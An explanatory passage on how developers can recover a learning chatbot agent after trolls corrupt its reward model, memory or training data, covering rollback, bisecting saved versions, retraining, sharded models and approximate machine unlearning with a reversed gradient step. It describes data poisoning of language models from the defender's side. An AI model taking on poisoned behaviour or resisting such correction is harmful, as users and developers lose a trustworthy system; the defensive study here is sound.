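Restoring the weights alone may not be enough. If trolls have corrupted the reward model, the restored agent will learn the same fault from it, and a false note in memory will remain unless the developer restores the memory too. The restored version also needs to pass the release gate together with all the components it will run with, because old components can cause new problems, as they did with Grok in July 2025.

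The developer must first find out when the fault appeared. With 40 saved versions, the developer can test the middle one, repeat this on the half that contains the change, and find the first bad version in about six rounds. Each round needs enough conversations to show the fault, which again is difficult if its trigger is rare.

Rolling back an agent also discards what it learned from honest users. If a studio updates its agent every five hours and discovers a troll's influence after 40 updates, restoring the version from before the attack loses more than eight days of learning. The studio can retrain on the saved data without the troll's messages, but many of the remaining ratings will be for replies the restored model wouldn't give. Berner and colleagues found that using data from about eight versions earlier significantly slowed OpenAI Five's early training. Its versions were only about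 a minute apart, so the eight-version figure doesn't apply to a chatbot, though learning from an outdated model's behaviour is a problem for both.

### Removing one user's influence

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The surest method is to retrain the model from a point before that data came in. Berner and colleagues retrained their system from scratch, although for a reason other than unlearning. This took two months and about 20% of the computing used for the original, and the new version beat the original in over 98% of games. Retraining needed relatively little computing because the researchers had already settled the design.

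"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" estimates that restarting training after each of some 20 major changes would have stretched the OpenAI Five project from 10 months to 40. To avoid such delays, developers usually build each version on the last one, even though the new version then inherits whatever trolls taught the old one.

Dividing the data can reduce the amount of retraining. The developer splits users into, say, 20 groups, trains a separate model on each group's data and combines the models' answers. Removing one user then means retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model learns from less data, and running 20 large language models for every reply would be expensive. The method also helps little against a troll with many fake accounts. If the system assigns 50 such accounts to groups at random, they will end up in about 18 of the 20 groups, so the developer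 has to retrain nearly all the models.

Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. A simple one runs imitation training in reverse:

**new θ = θ − η ∇ log π_θ(y | c)**

Here y is the text to remove, c is its context and η is the size of the step. The step makes the model less likely to produce y. Such methods can stop a model from repeating a particular passage or make it worse at answering questions on a chosen subject, and they take far less computation than retraining.

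As of 2026, unlearning methods can't guarantee that a large language model has lost everything it learned from someone. The formula lowers the probability of the troll's exact words, but the developer wants to remove their effect on all the model's replies. A shopkeeper that no longer repeats an insult may still be rude in different words. Larger steps remove more, but they also damage ordinary replies, and later training can bring back what seemed to be gone. The result is also hard to check, because the best comparison would be with a model retrained without the data, and the developer was trying to avoid the expense of retraining.

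Neither approach works unless the developer knows which messages to remove, and a troll may have influenced messages other than his own. If the shopkeeper insulted other players after learning from him, the logs also contain angry replies from those players, who did nothing wrong. To undo this, the developer needs a record of which version of the agent produced each reply and which data trained each version.
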